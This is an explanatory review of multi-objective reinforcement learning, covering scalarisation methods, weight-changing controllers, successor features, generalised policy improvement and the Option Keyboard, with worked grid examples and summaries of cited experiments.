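Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the two formulas on problems small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table. In one of these, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure and receives a penalty of 1 for every step. The more valuable treasures are farther away. Shah and Jeewa used a version with ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a concave front, one that curves inwards between its ends.

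They trained an agent with each formula under eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 steps per pair. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many undominated policies at once. They averaged the results over ten trials.

The second problem, Four-Room, has three objectives, one for each kind of shape the agent can collect. It required 64 weight vectors, with 800,000 steps for each. Pareto Q-learning could not handle a problem of this size.

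| Method | Solutions in Deep Sea Treasure (of 10) | Solutions in Four-Room |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 12 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 9 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | not run |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the linear agent found only the two ends of the front, as the geometry predicts. Their discounted returns were (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for the farthest. Choosing between them by coin flip would earn about (9.8, −4.8) on average, which is better in both objectives than one solution in between, at (6.78, −7.46). A user who cares about average returns and accepts a coin flip therefore doesn't need that solution, but a user who cares about the result of a single trip might.

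The missing solutions barely affect hypervolume, a popular measure of quality. Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed, very poor reference point. The linear agent's two solutions scored 777.7, or 97% of the 801.8 for the complete front.

The Chebyshev formula performed poorly even though it can in principle select any solution on the front. One likely cause is that the agent applied the formula to its estimates separately in each state, which is unreliable for a score that is not additive. Shah and Jeewa also saw both agents find solutions during training and later lose them, and many of the weight settings led to the same solution or to none.

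Linear scalarisation did better than Chebyshev in Four-Room, finding 12 solutions against 9 and reaching a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. These counts come from the paper's table, while its text gives 14 and 11. Nobody knows the true front, so the counts do not show how many solutions either agent missed. Shah and Jeewa suggest that many of the solutions lie outside the dents, where weighted sums can reach them. Two small problems are not enough to rank the formulas in general, but they show that Chebyshev can find fewer solutions in practice even though it can reach more in theory.

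More recent work also points to training as a cause of missing trade-offs. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection that weighted sums miss the dents, but still use weighted sums themselves. In their robot-control tests, the updates that would improve different rewards conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps. When they combined the rewards at a different point in training and added a term that encourages different behaviour under different weights, their agent found a broader range of good trade-offs than earlier methods. A gap in an agent's solutions is therefore weak evidence of a dent in the front.

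### Can a single reward express every goal?

The objection to weighted sums is part of a wider dispute about whether an agent ever needs more than one reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. The *Survey* points out that to apply this to a problem with several objectives, the designer must first choose a rule that turns the vector return into one number, then find an ordinary reward function whose expected return equals that number.

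The first step fails if nobody knows the user's preferences in time, as with the price of pollution credits. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues agree that the utility a user gets from a policy is a single number, but they object that fixing the formula for that number before the agent has to learn may be impossible or undesirable.

The second step is easy if the rule is a weighted sum, because the weighted reward already suffices. It is harder if the user's utility is the smaller of two totals. If each episode matters by itself, the designer can add the running totals to the state and give the agent the user's utility as a reward at the end of the episode. This single reward correctly favours (0.45, 0.45) over the other two policies. However, adding the totals makes the set of states much larger, which the *Survey* warns can make the problem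 intractable.

If the user cares about the averages over many episodes, they strictly prefer the coin flip's (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). No reward given within single episodes can represent this preference, because the coin flip's expected total reward always lies between those of the two policies it mixes and so can't exceed both. A defender of the reward hypothesis could treat the whole series of episodes as one long task and give the utility as the reward at the end. A single reward would then be enough, but it would no longer be a fixed weighted sum of the components.

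## What is gained by changing the weights as the agent acts?

A controller that changes the weights during an episode can produce paths that no fixed weighting selects. Switching between rewards in this way is a separate ability from mixing them, and a designer can build an agent with either or both.

### Switching and mixing

Suppose the dungeon character chooses between a and b twice in a row and earns the following totals without discounting. As before, exploring has a weight of w and eating a weight of 1 − w.

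| Path | Exploring total | Eating total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 3 | 0 | 3w |
| a, then b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, then b | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − w) |
| b, then a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better of a-a and b-b always has a weighted total of at least 1.5, so no fixed weighting selects a-b. A controller can reach a-b by changing the weights after the first choice. With all the weight on exploring, the character starts with a, because a-a has an exploring total of 3. If the controller then moves all the weight to eating, the character chooses b, because a second a would bring no food. Less extreme weights also work, as long as the exploring weight is above ½ for the first choice and below ⅓ for the second.

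This example needs switching but no mixing, so a controller with one option per reward is enough. Choosing between a-a and b-b by coin flip earns more of both component rewards on average than a-b does. The controller therefore gains from a-b only if that path earns task reward, for instance by leading to a key that adds to neither component reward.

The reverse is true in the original fork, where a fixed mixture can take the middle passage but a controller that only switches between single-reward options never will.

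Now put the fork in front of the two choices, so that every passage leads to the same pair. The four possible designs can reach different parts of this level:

| | Weights fixed for the episode | Weights changed during the episode |
|---|---|---|
| One reward at a time | Neither | Path a-b |
| Mixtures of rewards | Middle passage | Both |

Matthews and colleagues compared four kinds of agent in NetHack. One learned only from the reward for exploring, one learned from a fixed sum of several rewards, one had an option for each reward, and one had a controller that could change the mixture.

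### Which policies a controller can reach

No fixed weighting selects the path a-b, but each of its two actions is the best one under some weights, given where the character stands. Alegre and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that in every state, a task's optimal action is also optimal for some weights in the simplex. A controller that can change the weights in every state can then reproduce the task's optimal policy by choosing weights that make that action the best one. This holds even if the task reward is not a weighted sum of the component rewards. The theorem concerns low-level behaviour assembled from a few trained policies, but the same reasoning applies to any low-level policy that is optimal under every weighting.

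The condition applies to states that an agent with fixed weights would never visit. In the example, the character chooses b at the second step because the eating weight is high, but a character with that weight from the start would have chosen b at the first step too and would never have reached that state. An exactly optimal policy still acts well in such states, but a trained policy may not, because it rarely encountered them in training.

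Alegre and colleagues tested the idea in a 10 × 10 grid with two types of item, where the agent had to collect every item of one type before any of the other. Fixed weights express this order poorly. With equal weights, the agent goes to whichever items are closest, and with very unequal weights, it still gets a reward for picking up an item of the wrong type along the way. Two methods whose controllers could change the weights solved the task, while an agent that learned directly over primitive actions failed.

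If no weights make the best action in some state optimal, then no schedule of weights will produce it. Policy D at the fork is a simple case. Alegre and colleagues give a less obvious one, in which the task reward is itself a weighted sum of the component rewards, but with weights that differ from state to state. In their example, a state offers four actions, and the task reward is 2 for the best one, 0 for another and −3 for each of the other two. The best action's component rewards total (1, 1). The other actions could have totals of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), which would fit these numbers. Since (1, 1) is the average of those three, its weighted total is the average of theirs under any weights, including negative ones, and so can't exceed the largest of them. The controller must apply one set of weights to all four outcomes when it chooses, whereas the task reward applies a different set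 to each.

### When switching adds nothing

The optimal policy for a given set of weights has, by definition, the highest weighted return of all policies, including any that a controller could produce by switching weights. So if the task reward is a fixed weighted sum of the component rewards, and the controller and the low-level policy discount the future equally, the controller can't improve on the policy that is optimal for those weights.

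The same holds when the task reward is one of the components, as in NetHack, where the task is to explore. A perfectly trained exploring policy would eat when the character was hungry, even without a controller to switch policies. Any benefit from switching here must come from a shortcoming of the low-level policy, such as imperfect training or a short planning horizon. The game has billions of possible situations, so it is safe to assume that training is imperfect. But the size of the benefit then depends on how agents learn, and can't be predicted from the geometry of reachable policies.

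When the task reward is outside the components, like the key at the end of a-b, switching weights can help even if the low-level policy is perfect for every weighting.

### The cost of having more choices

More weight vectors give the controller more behaviours, but also more to learn. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, separate these two effects. They measure performance by regret, the reward that a learner misses compared with a policy that is optimal from the start. Let ρ be the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve, and ρ_O the highest that a controller can achieve with its options. After T steps, the regret is

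regret = (T·ρ_O − reward earned) + T·(ρ − ρ_O)

The formula follows from adding and subtracting T·ρ_O. The first part is the regret in the controller's own problem, which is what it loses while it learns to use its options well. The second part is the loss from options that cannot express the optimal policy. It grows in proportion to T because even a controller that has finished learning keeps losing the same average amount per step.

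Suppose the character meets the fork once every ten steps, and the only task reward is an item worth 1 in the middle passage. With one option per reward, ρ is 0.1 and ρ_O is zero. After 10,000 steps the character has missed 1,000 items, and the controller could not have learned to avoid this. Adding an equal mixture to the list of options removes the loss, but the controller must then learn that the new option is the useful one.

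Fruit and Lazaric prove an upper bound on the learning loss that grows with the square root of the number of options, other things being equal. Going from 5 single-reward options to the 243 weight settings in NetHack would raise such a bound about sevenfold. Whether the larger set is worthwhile depends on how long the agent trains. In a hypothetical case, a small set loses 10·√T over T steps while the controller learns, plus 0.01 per step because it lacks some useful options, and a large set that lacks none loses 70·√T. After a million steps, the small set has lost 20,000 and the large one 70,000. The losses are equal at 36 million steps. After 100 million, the small set has lost 1.1 million and the large one 700,000.

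The square root is probably too pessimistic for a neural network. The bound is for an algorithm that estimates the effects of each option separately, while a network that has tried an exploring weight of 0.5 has also learned something about 0.6. But many weight vectors produce the same behaviour, so they give the controller more options to search without adding new behaviours. This may be one reason three levels per weight worked better than continuous weights in NetHack.

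Matthews and colleagues cite the decomposition as a reason to offer mixtures instead of one option per reward. For their task, the argument depends on imperfect low-level policies, since a perfect exploring option would already make the second part of the regret zero. The decomposition also assumes fixed options, but their low-level policy learns alongside the controller, so both parts change during training.

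The length of the options also matters. In one experiment, Fruit and Lazaric replaced the four moves of a grid with four options that each keep moving in one direction for up to m steps and can stop after any step. The agent could still reach the target by the shortest path. As m increased, regret first fell because the agent explored the grid in longer strides, then rose until the options were worse than single moves. In theory, the best m grows roughly with the square root of the grid's width.

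They also analysed options that always move exactly m steps. The shortest path to the target is still available, but reaching a neighbouring square can become so hard that no value of m meets their condition for an advantage over single moves. The same problem can arise when a controller of reward weights chooses how long to keep them. The NetHack controllers largely avoid it because they can choose a duration of one step.

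### A learned map from states to weights

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, trained a controller whose task reward was not one of the component rewards. They first trained a policy that accepts any weights, then froze it and trained a network to choose weights from the current state. They call this map from states to weights an "emotional preference" but do not claim that the agent has feelings.

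The basic environment is a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. The agent starts with 6 units of energy and spends one on every action. It can move, collect something, or end the episode by asking for help. One component reward is for achievement, which comes mainly from fruit, and the other is for energy, which comes from batteries. The controller's reward is 1 for every step the agent survives.

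Liu and colleagues compared the learned map with eleven fixed weightings and two hand-written rules. One rule puts all the weight on energy while any battery remains and all of it on achievement afterwards, so it switches between single rewards. Their results therefore fill all four cells of the earlier table. The numbers are average survival times in steps, and the cells for fixed weightings show the best one of each kind.

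| | Fixed weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| One reward at a time | 11.98 | 14.53 (battery rule) |
| Mixtures of rewards | 12.88 | 14.97 (learned map) |

Most of the gain came from switching. The agent survived about 2.6 steps longer with the battery rule, which switches between the two single rewards, than with the best single reward. The best fixed mixture added only 0.9 steps. The learned map beat the battery rule by 0.44 steps, but this can't be attributed to mixing alone, because a better switching rule might have done as well as the learned map.

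The timing of the weight changes also mattered. The other rule put 90% of the weight on energy when the agent had 3 units or fewer, and 90% on achievement otherwise. An agent using this rule survived for 11.81 steps, fewer than an agent with equal weights throughout.

The learned map resembled the battery rule. More than half of the states the agent visited had weights close to pure energy, and in 93% of the states with weights close to pure achievement, no battery was left. The main difference was that agents with fixed weights or the battery rule ended practically every episode by asking for help, which cut their survival short. With the learned map, the agent did so in 64% of episodes, although it collected almost exactly as many batteries as with the battery rule.

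A separate agent that learned to survive directly, without the frozen policy, lasted 16.00 steps. Liu and colleagues explain its lead of about one step by the limited behaviours of the frozen policy, and they prove a bound on the loss this can cause:

gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ε · V

Here V is the highest value that an unrestricted policy can achieve from any state, and ε measures how far the available behaviours are from the optimal policy in the worst state, as the sum of the differences in each action's probability. Another factor in the formula always equals 1. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ) accounts for how an error in one state can recur over a long future, and it is 99 at the paper's discount factor of 0.99.

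The bound is of very little use for their own experiment. The frozen policy and some optimal policy each pick a single action in every state, so the distance between them in a state is 0 if some weights select the optimal action and 2 if none do. If no weights select it in even one state, the bound rises to 198 times V, yet the gap can never exceed V because survival rewards are never negative. The bound is therefore informative only when ε = 0, where the gap disappears, and this is essentially the condition in the theorem of Alegre and colleagues. It could be more informative for low-level policies that act partly at random, but only if ε were below about 0.01.

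Difficulty in training the controller may also contribute to the missing step of survival. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the controller is hard to train by following gradients, because the frozen policy's action switches abruptly as the weights change. Their basic grid has only about 70,000 states, so calculating the best possible controller exactly could show how much of the gap each cause explains.

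### From small grids to racing cars

The advantage was smaller in a harder version of the same game. Liu and colleagues added a safety reward, a second fruit tree and a danger zone on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent survived for 14.81 steps with the learned map and 14.24 with the best fixed weighting, which put all the weight on energy. The gain was 4%, compared with 16% in the basic grid. A battery rule gave 14.39 steps, and direct training gave 16.26.

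Switching also had a side effect on this grid. The controller sometimes put all the weight on energy when no batteries were left to collect. Liu and colleagues trace this to gaps in the frozen policy's training. An agent with a fixed energy weighting usually asks for help soon after collecting the batteries, so the policy gets little training in the states that would follow. In some of those states the policy happens not to ask for help. The controller learned to use this to survive longer, so the weights at those times were not a reliable guide to what the agent was trying to do.

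Experiments in grids like these can confirm that switching reaches useful behaviours and that a controller can discover them, but they are a poor guide to how large the benefit would be in a large task. In both of these grids, direct training worked better than the controller, so a designer who cared only about survival would not have needed weights. In the item-collection grid, the controller did better because direct learning failed. The case for a controller is strongest where learning over primitive actions is hard, which is rarely true in tiny grids. Liu and colleagues likewise describe their experiments as a test of feasibility, not of scalability.

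Model predictive control provides evidence from a more realistic setting. This method steers a vehicle by repeatedly planning a short distance ahead and carrying out the first part of the plan. The planner minimises a weighted sum of penalties for things such as leaving the intended line or turning the wheel too sharply, and these weights play the same role as reward weights. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) used reinforcement learning to change the weights while a simulated full-scale car drove around a racetrack.

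They first searched for good fixed sets of weights, judging each set by the car's largest sideways error and its typical error in speed. Some sets suited straights and others suited curves. A controller then chose among them according to the car's state and the track ahead. After training, the controller achieved a combination of the two errors beyond the Pareto front of the fixed sets. The car drove acceptably even before this training, because every set the controller could choose had to be safe on the whole track.

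Beating the front is consistent with the rule that switching can't improve on an optimal policy for a weighted sum, because the planner looks only a short way ahead and the largest error on a lap is not a sum over time steps. Either condition can let a controller improve the result. Both are common in engineering, so the experiment, though simulated, is better evidence than the grids that changing weights can help in practice.

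Learning to choose the weights still takes a lot of training. Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, point out that the controller affects the car only through the planner, and that each choice of weights changes the situations the controller faces later. They calculated how small changes in the weights would alter the planner's solution and used this as extra guidance during training. In two detailed racing simulators, where they deliberately gave the planner an inaccurate model of the car, this method matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning with up to 70.6% fewer samples. Both methods change the weights during the drive, so the comparison measures the saving in training and not the controller's advantage over fixed weights.

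## How can weighted behaviours be built from policies already learned?

A controller that changes the weights needs a low-level behaviour for every weight vector it might choose. Training a separate policy for each of the 243 weight settings in NetHack would take 243 training runs. It takes less computation to train a few base policies, learn how well each performs on every component reward, and use this information to assemble the other behaviours while the agent acts.

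### Successor features

Suppose a designer has trained an exploring policy for the dungeon character and wants to know how good it would be under other weights. The character doesn't have to play again if the agent has learned two numbers for each state s and action a. They are the exploring total ψ₁(s, a) and the eating total ψ₂(s, a) that the character can expect, with discounting, if it takes action a and then follows the policy. The policy's value under weights w₁ and w₂ is

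Q_w(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ·(w₁·r₁(t) + w₂·r₂(t))] = w₁·ψ₁(s, a) + w₂·ψ₂(s, a)

The second step moves the weights outside the expectation, which is allowed because they are constants. With any number of rewards, the value is the dot product w·ψ(s, a). If moving east leads to totals of 6 for exploring and 2 for eating, its value is 4 under equal weights and 2.8 under weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call the list ψ the policy's successor features. Successor features generalise Dayan's successor representation (1993), which predicts how often a policy will visit each state. Like ordinary values, they can be defined recursively, as the component rewards of the next step plus γ times the successor features of whatever the policy does after that. Standard algorithms can therefore learn them with a component reward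 in place of the usual reward, though the agent has to learn one number per component reward instead of a single value.

A policy's successor features, averaged over the starting states, are its vector return. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, point out that researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had been learning the same quantity under a different name, so they and researchers working on successor features can use each other's algorithms.

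The dot product evaluates a policy but doesn't improve it, so an exploring policy is still a poor way to find food, whatever weights the designer chooses.

### Generalised policy improvement

A standard way to improve a policy is to compute the value of every action under it and take the best action in each state. Generalised policy improvement does this with several policies at once. In each state, the agent computes the value w·ψ of every action under every base policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

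In the next version of the dungeon fork, each passage leads to rooms where the character has more choices, so the character's totals depend on which policy it follows after entering. The first number in each pair is the total for exploring and the second is for eating.

| Passage | Totals if it then follows the exploring policy | Totals if it then follows the eating policy | Best value at ½ and ½ |
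|---|---|---|---|
| North | (10, 0) | (8, 1) | 5 |
| Middle | (8, 5) | (5, 9) | 7 |
| South | (1, 8) | (0, 10) | 5 |

The exploring policy goes north, where it can earn 10 for exploring, and the eating policy goes south for the same reason. With equal weights, the combined policy takes the middle passage, which neither base policy would enter. It will earn at least 7 there, and possibly more because the character repeats the comparison at every later step.

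The guarantee holds for any set of base policies. Taking the best action in the table and then following the matching policy is at least as good as following any one base policy from the start. Choosing the same way at each later step can't lower the value. This argument uses only the policies' values, so, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes, the theorem doesn't require successor features. Successor features reduce the computation needed to apply it, because the agent can fill in the table for new weights with a few multiplications.

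The combined policy is not always optimal, because each entry in the table is calculated as if the agent followed a single base policy after the next step. Suppose the middle passage leads to a second fork, with three rooms worth (8, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 8). The north passage is worth (10, 0), the south passage is worth (0, 10), and the fourth is empty. After the middle passage, the exploring policy would choose the first room and the eating policy the last, so under equal weights the middle passage appears to be worth only 4. The combined policy therefore goes north or south and earns 5. The best plan is to take the middle passage and then the middle room, which would earn 7.

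### How large the loss can be

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for base policies that are each optimal for their own weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (R·D + ε)

D is the distance from the requested weights to the nearest weights that have a base policy, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. R is the maximum length of the vector of component rewards in a single step. An agent therefore does nearly as well as possible on new weights if it has already trained on similar ones and its value estimates are accurate. The factor in front accounts for mistakes that recur over a long future.

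This factor is 200 at γ = 0.99. If R is 1 and the only base policies are for pure exploring and pure eating, equal weights are at a distance of 0.71 from both, and the bound allows a loss of up to 141. No policy can earn more than about 71 under those weights, so the bound is useless here if rewards are never negative. With fifteen evenly spaced base policies, every weight vector on the segment would be within 0.05 of one of them, and the bound would fall below 10 if the value estimates were exact. Covering a triangle or a larger simplex this densely takes many more policies.

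The bound describes the worst case, and the method did much better than that in experiments. In one, an agent moved through four rooms to a goal and could pick up objects of three classes on the way. The value of each class changed at random every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in total. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues report that their agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies without combining them. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. They also trained a simulated arm to reach four of twelve targets. Practice on one target improved its performance on all the others, including the eight it never trained on.

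### Keys and chords

Generalised policy improvement can follow any weights, but something has to choose them. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses a controller for this. The name comes from a 2016 talk by Richard Sutton, who compared an agent's actions to piano keys. A conventional agent presses one key at a time, and every note has the same length. Options allow longer notes, and Sutton proposed that agents should also be able to play chords.

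In the Option Keyboard, each key is a base policy with its own component reward. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues call these rewards cumulants or pseudo-rewards, since they need not relate to the task. They also add a termination action to the agent's ordinary actions. A pseudo-reward can include a bonus for stopping, and the option ends when this bonus exceeds what the agent expects to gain by continuing. Adding the pseudo-rewards together also adds their stopping bonuses, so a combined behaviour has its own rule for when to end. The rewards can depend on what has happened since the option began. For example, the pseudo-reward for an eating option can subtract a point for every step the option continues after a meal.

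To combine the keys, the agent needs a value function for each base policy on every pseudo-reward, including those of the other policies. With d pseudo-rewards and one policy for each, there are d × d value functions, or 4 for two pseudo-rewards and 25 for five.

The controller (the "player" in the paper) picks a weight vector. The keyboard then chooses primitive actions by generalised policy improvement until it selects the termination action, when it returns the accumulated task reward to the controller, which picks again. The controller can use any standard learning algorithm, treating the keyboard as its environment. If the designer later changes the list of weight vectors, only the controller has to learn again.

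Chords can be useful even when the controller could produce the same behaviour by switching between single keys. The combined policy makes those switches automatically, so the controller has fewer decisions to learn.

### Why not average the policies?

A designer could also combine two policies directly by averaging the actions they choose. Suppose one policy steers a character around the left side of a pillar and another steers it around the right. Averaging their directions sends the character straight into the pillar. If the designer adds the policies' rewards instead, the sum still rewards getting past the pillar by either route.

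Barreto, Borsa and colleagues also note that a weighted sum of rewards cannot express a strict "and". If each of two rewards gives one point per step, a step that satisfies both gives two points, but three steps that each satisfy only one give a total of three. A designer who wants both at the same moment needs a separate reward for that.

Another shortcut is to add the policies' values, which Barreto, Borsa and colleagues call additive value composition. An action's score is the weighted sum of the exploring policy's value for exploring and the eating policy's value for eating. This needs only d value functions, but it combines totals from two different futures when the character can experience only one.

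Additive composition goes wrong if the second fork loses its middle room and keeps only those worth (8, 0) and (0, 8). The exploring policy could still earn 8 for exploring there and the eating policy 8 for eating, so additive composition gives the middle passage a score of 8 under equal weights. North and south score 5 each, so the character goes down the middle, where it can earn only 4. Generalised policy improvement avoids this mistake because it uses the extra value functions to evaluate each policy on both rewards.

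### What negative weights add

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues tested the keyboard on a 12 × 12 grid, where an agent had to manage its supplies of two nutrients. One food contained the first nutrient, another the second, and a third both. The supplies fell slightly at every step, and the value of a nutrient depended on how much of it the agent already had. In one version, the agent gained 5 points for each unit of the second nutrient while it had between 5 and 15 units, and lost a point for each unit otherwise.

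The keyboard had two base policies, one for each nutrient, and each behaviour ended after one item of food. The controller could set each weight to −1, 0 or 1, but not both to 0, which gives eight weight vectors. The researchers compared it with a controller that had only the two base policies and with an agent that learned directly over the four moves. Which of these two did better depended on the values of the nutrients, but the controller with eight weight vectors matched or beat both in every version of the task.

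Four simpler versions help explain the advantage. In each, the researchers added one combination at a time to the two base policies.

| Value of the nutrients | Base policies alone | Combinations that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Both always good | Good | None |
| First good, second bad | Below the best | (1, −1) |
| First good, second good only up to a limit | Below the best | (1, −1) |
| Both good only up to a limit | Very poor | (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) |

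Every useful combination had a negative weight. With weights of (1, 0), the second nutrient doesn't affect the agent's reward, so the agent will walk over the wrong food if that is the shortest route, and it has no reason to prefer food with only the first nutrient to food with both. Weights of (1, −1) give it a reason to avoid the second nutrient. When the agent has too much of both nutrients, it should stop eating until its supplies fall, but no weights on the simplex reward it for leaving food alone. In the last version, the controller with only the base policies kept eating because it had no other option.

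Separate rewards for avoiding each nutrient would do the same on the simplex but would require more base policies. If the agent may want, avoid or ignore each of five nutrients, it can have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of preferences. The keyboard can approximate all of them with five base policies.

How well negative weights work also depends on how the designer trained the base policies. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) tested policies for collecting two types of item. When each base policy had learned from only one reward, the combined policy failed on tasks where it had to collect one type and avoid the other. A policy that has never had to avoid an item will walk over it, and the values that the agent combines reflect this behaviour. Alver and Precup fixed the problem by training each base policy with a positive weight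 on one type and a negative weight on the other. In the nutrient grid, each behaviour stopped after one item, which may be why base policies trained on single nutrients were good enough.

### Three directions for a robot

The second keyboard experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot earned a point each time it reached a target, which then moved. The base policies made it walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, for eight steps at a time. The controller could choose among four, six or eight evenly spaced directions, or pick any direction.

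Speed in any direction is a weighted sum of the speeds to the east and to the north, so each base policy needed only two value functions. Negative weights are also needed here, because non-negative weights produce only directions between east and north.

An agent that learned to control the joints directly made little progress because it had to reach a target by chance before it could receive any reward. A controller that used the three base policies learned much faster, even counting the time spent training them, and adding combined directions gave another large improvement. Using more directions slowed learning, as one would expect with a larger set of options, but improved final performance.

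The robot relied mostly on a single base policy when the requested direction was close to one it had learned. Between the learned directions, it often took actions that matched none of the three policies, so the improvement came from combining policies and not only from switching between them better.

Generalised policy improvement also beat additive value composition in this experiment. The additive method was designed for policies trained with an entropy bonus, so Barreto, Borsa and colleagues also trained keyboards with six different bonus sizes and kept the one that worked best for the additive method. Generalised policy improvement still did better with that keyboard. This is good evidence that it is the better method for walking in a chosen direction, but one task isn't enough to rank the methods in general.

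### Choosing the base policies

A designer who picks base policies by hand may pick the wrong ones. At the two-stage fork, combining the exploring and eating policies could not produce the best plan for equal weights. A single policy trained for equal weights would have been enough to produce all three good outcomes. It would take the middle passage and the middle room, so its successor features at the first fork would be (10, 0) for north, (7, 7) for the middle and (0, 10) for south. Generalised policy improvement could then select any of the three passages, depending on the weights.

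A designer can choose training weights systematically by looking for those where the known policies are most likely to fall short. The earlier policies A and B have vector returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a weight of w on exploring, the best known return is the larger of w and 1 − w, which has a kink at w = 0.5. Weights where such kinks occur are called corner weights. The largest gap between the best known return and the true optimum is always at a corner weight or at a corner of the simplex, so the designer trains the next policy at w = 0.5 and finds C, with a return of (0.7, 0.7). Adding C creates new kinks at 0.3 and 0.7, but training there brings no improvement, which proves that A, B and C form a convex coverage set.

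This method is called optimistic linear support because it starts with the corner weight where the possible improvement is largest. Before finding C, the designer knows from the existing optima only that no policy earns more than 1 on either reward, so the return at w = 0.5 could be as high as 1, an improvement of 0.5. Once the designer knows that C is optimal at w = 0.5, the possible improvement at each new kink is at most 0.12. If the designer can tolerate a loss of that size, the search can stop.

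Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva combined this search with successor features. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure, generalised policy improvement could recover the entire convex coverage set after their agent had learned only three policies. With a simulated arm and four targets, the agent needed five policies, while two other ways of choosing weights still fell short after about fifteen.

### The Option Keyboard Basis

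A keyboard should need even fewer base policies, because its controller can change the weights from state to state. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre and colleagues introduce the Option Keyboard Basis, a method that adds a policy only when the controller needs it. It starts with one policy, trained for equal weights, and a controller that receives the requested weights along with the state. After training the controller, the algorithm checks the corner weights for tasks that no controller could solve with the current base policies. It trains a new base policy for one of these tasks, removes any redundant policies, and repeats until no such tasks remain.

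The check tests whether any action would improve on what a fully trained controller does. Suppose the base policies at the two-stage fork are the exploring and eating policies, and the requested weights are equal. The controller earns 5 at the first fork. It would earn 7 if it could enter the middle passage and then choose its own weights at the second fork, so that action has an advantage of 2. No weights can select an action with a positive advantage, since a fully trained controller would otherwise have learned to select it. Here, the middle passage ranks below north or south whenever at least one weight is positive, and below the empty passage when both are negative.

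Alegre and colleagues prove that their algorithm never ends with more base policies than the smallest convex coverage set contains, and that the controller can then behave optimally for every weight vector in the simplex. The algorithm may still need just as many policies if no optimal policy can be assembled from the others. The proof assumes that every training run produces an exactly optimal policy and that the controller finds the best combination whenever one exists. In their experiments, they estimated advantages from a sample of past experience and stopped each round of controller training early, so the experimental results matter more than the guarantee for anyone using neural networks.

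The new method was compared with the earlier one of Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, which has no controller. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment, but the new one had to use half of them to train its controller. All results are averages over 15 runs.

In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. The new method came close to the best possible performance with two or three base policies. In Highway, a car earns rewards for driving fast, keeping to the rightmost lane and not changing lanes. The new method again did better than the earlier one. A version that picked the weights for new base policies at random did well in Minecart but worse in Highway, so choosing the weights carefully can matter.

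One drive in Highway shows how the controller simplifies the problem. For the first ten steps, it kept its weights almost constant while the car repeatedly steered, accelerated and idled. It then switched to a base policy that favours the right lane, and later returned to the first policy to gain speed.

The third test, FetchPickAndPlace, used a robot arm that moves a block. It had two, four, six or eight targets, and each component reward measured how close the block was to a different target. As the number of targets increased, the advantage over the earlier method grew, but the advantage over choosing weights at random shrank. Alegre and colleagues suggest that more rewards give the controller more ways to combine any set of policies, so the choice of policies matters less.

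The Option Keyboard Basis was also compared with Alver and Precup's method on the item-collection task described earlier, in which the agent must collect all items of one type first. Alver and Precup use one base policy per reward, and their theorem shows that this is enough to earn the largest possible total on any weighted sum. But the theorem ignores discounting, so the agent may take an unnecessarily long route. It also assumes that actions have no random effects and that the agent can collect each type without touching the other. The Option Keyboard Basis learned the task faster, though its base policies may not be the only reason, since its controller could choose any weights while the other method's was limited to a short list.

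Learning directly over primitive actions failed in that comparison. However, Alver and Precup had found that it succeeded in a similar task with fewer items, and their own method only matched its final performance there. The failure may therefore depend on the size of the problem or the training budget, so it is weak evidence that such tasks need a keyboard.

### What assembly costs

The designer has to train the base policies before training the controller. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues used 5 million steps for the nutrient grid, though they thought a tenth of that would have been enough, and 10 million for the robot. This training is easier to justify when many tasks use the same base policies, as the different versions of the nutrient grid did. For a single task such as exploring NetHack, all of it serves one controller. Matthews and colleagues avoid the separate stage by training the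 base policies and the controller together.

Errors in the learned values are a greater concern. Generalised policy improvement takes the largest of many estimates, which tends to favour those that are too high by chance. The risk grows with the number of base policies and rewards. Alegre and colleagues tried to reduce it by training ten networks and using the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each update.

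A controller can compensate for some of these errors. If a base policy makes the robot walk slightly too far to the left, the controller can choose a direction further to the right a few steps later. It can also behave optimally with inaccurate values, as long as some weights rank the right action highest in each state. The controller still has to find those weights, and it may miss some task reward while searching.

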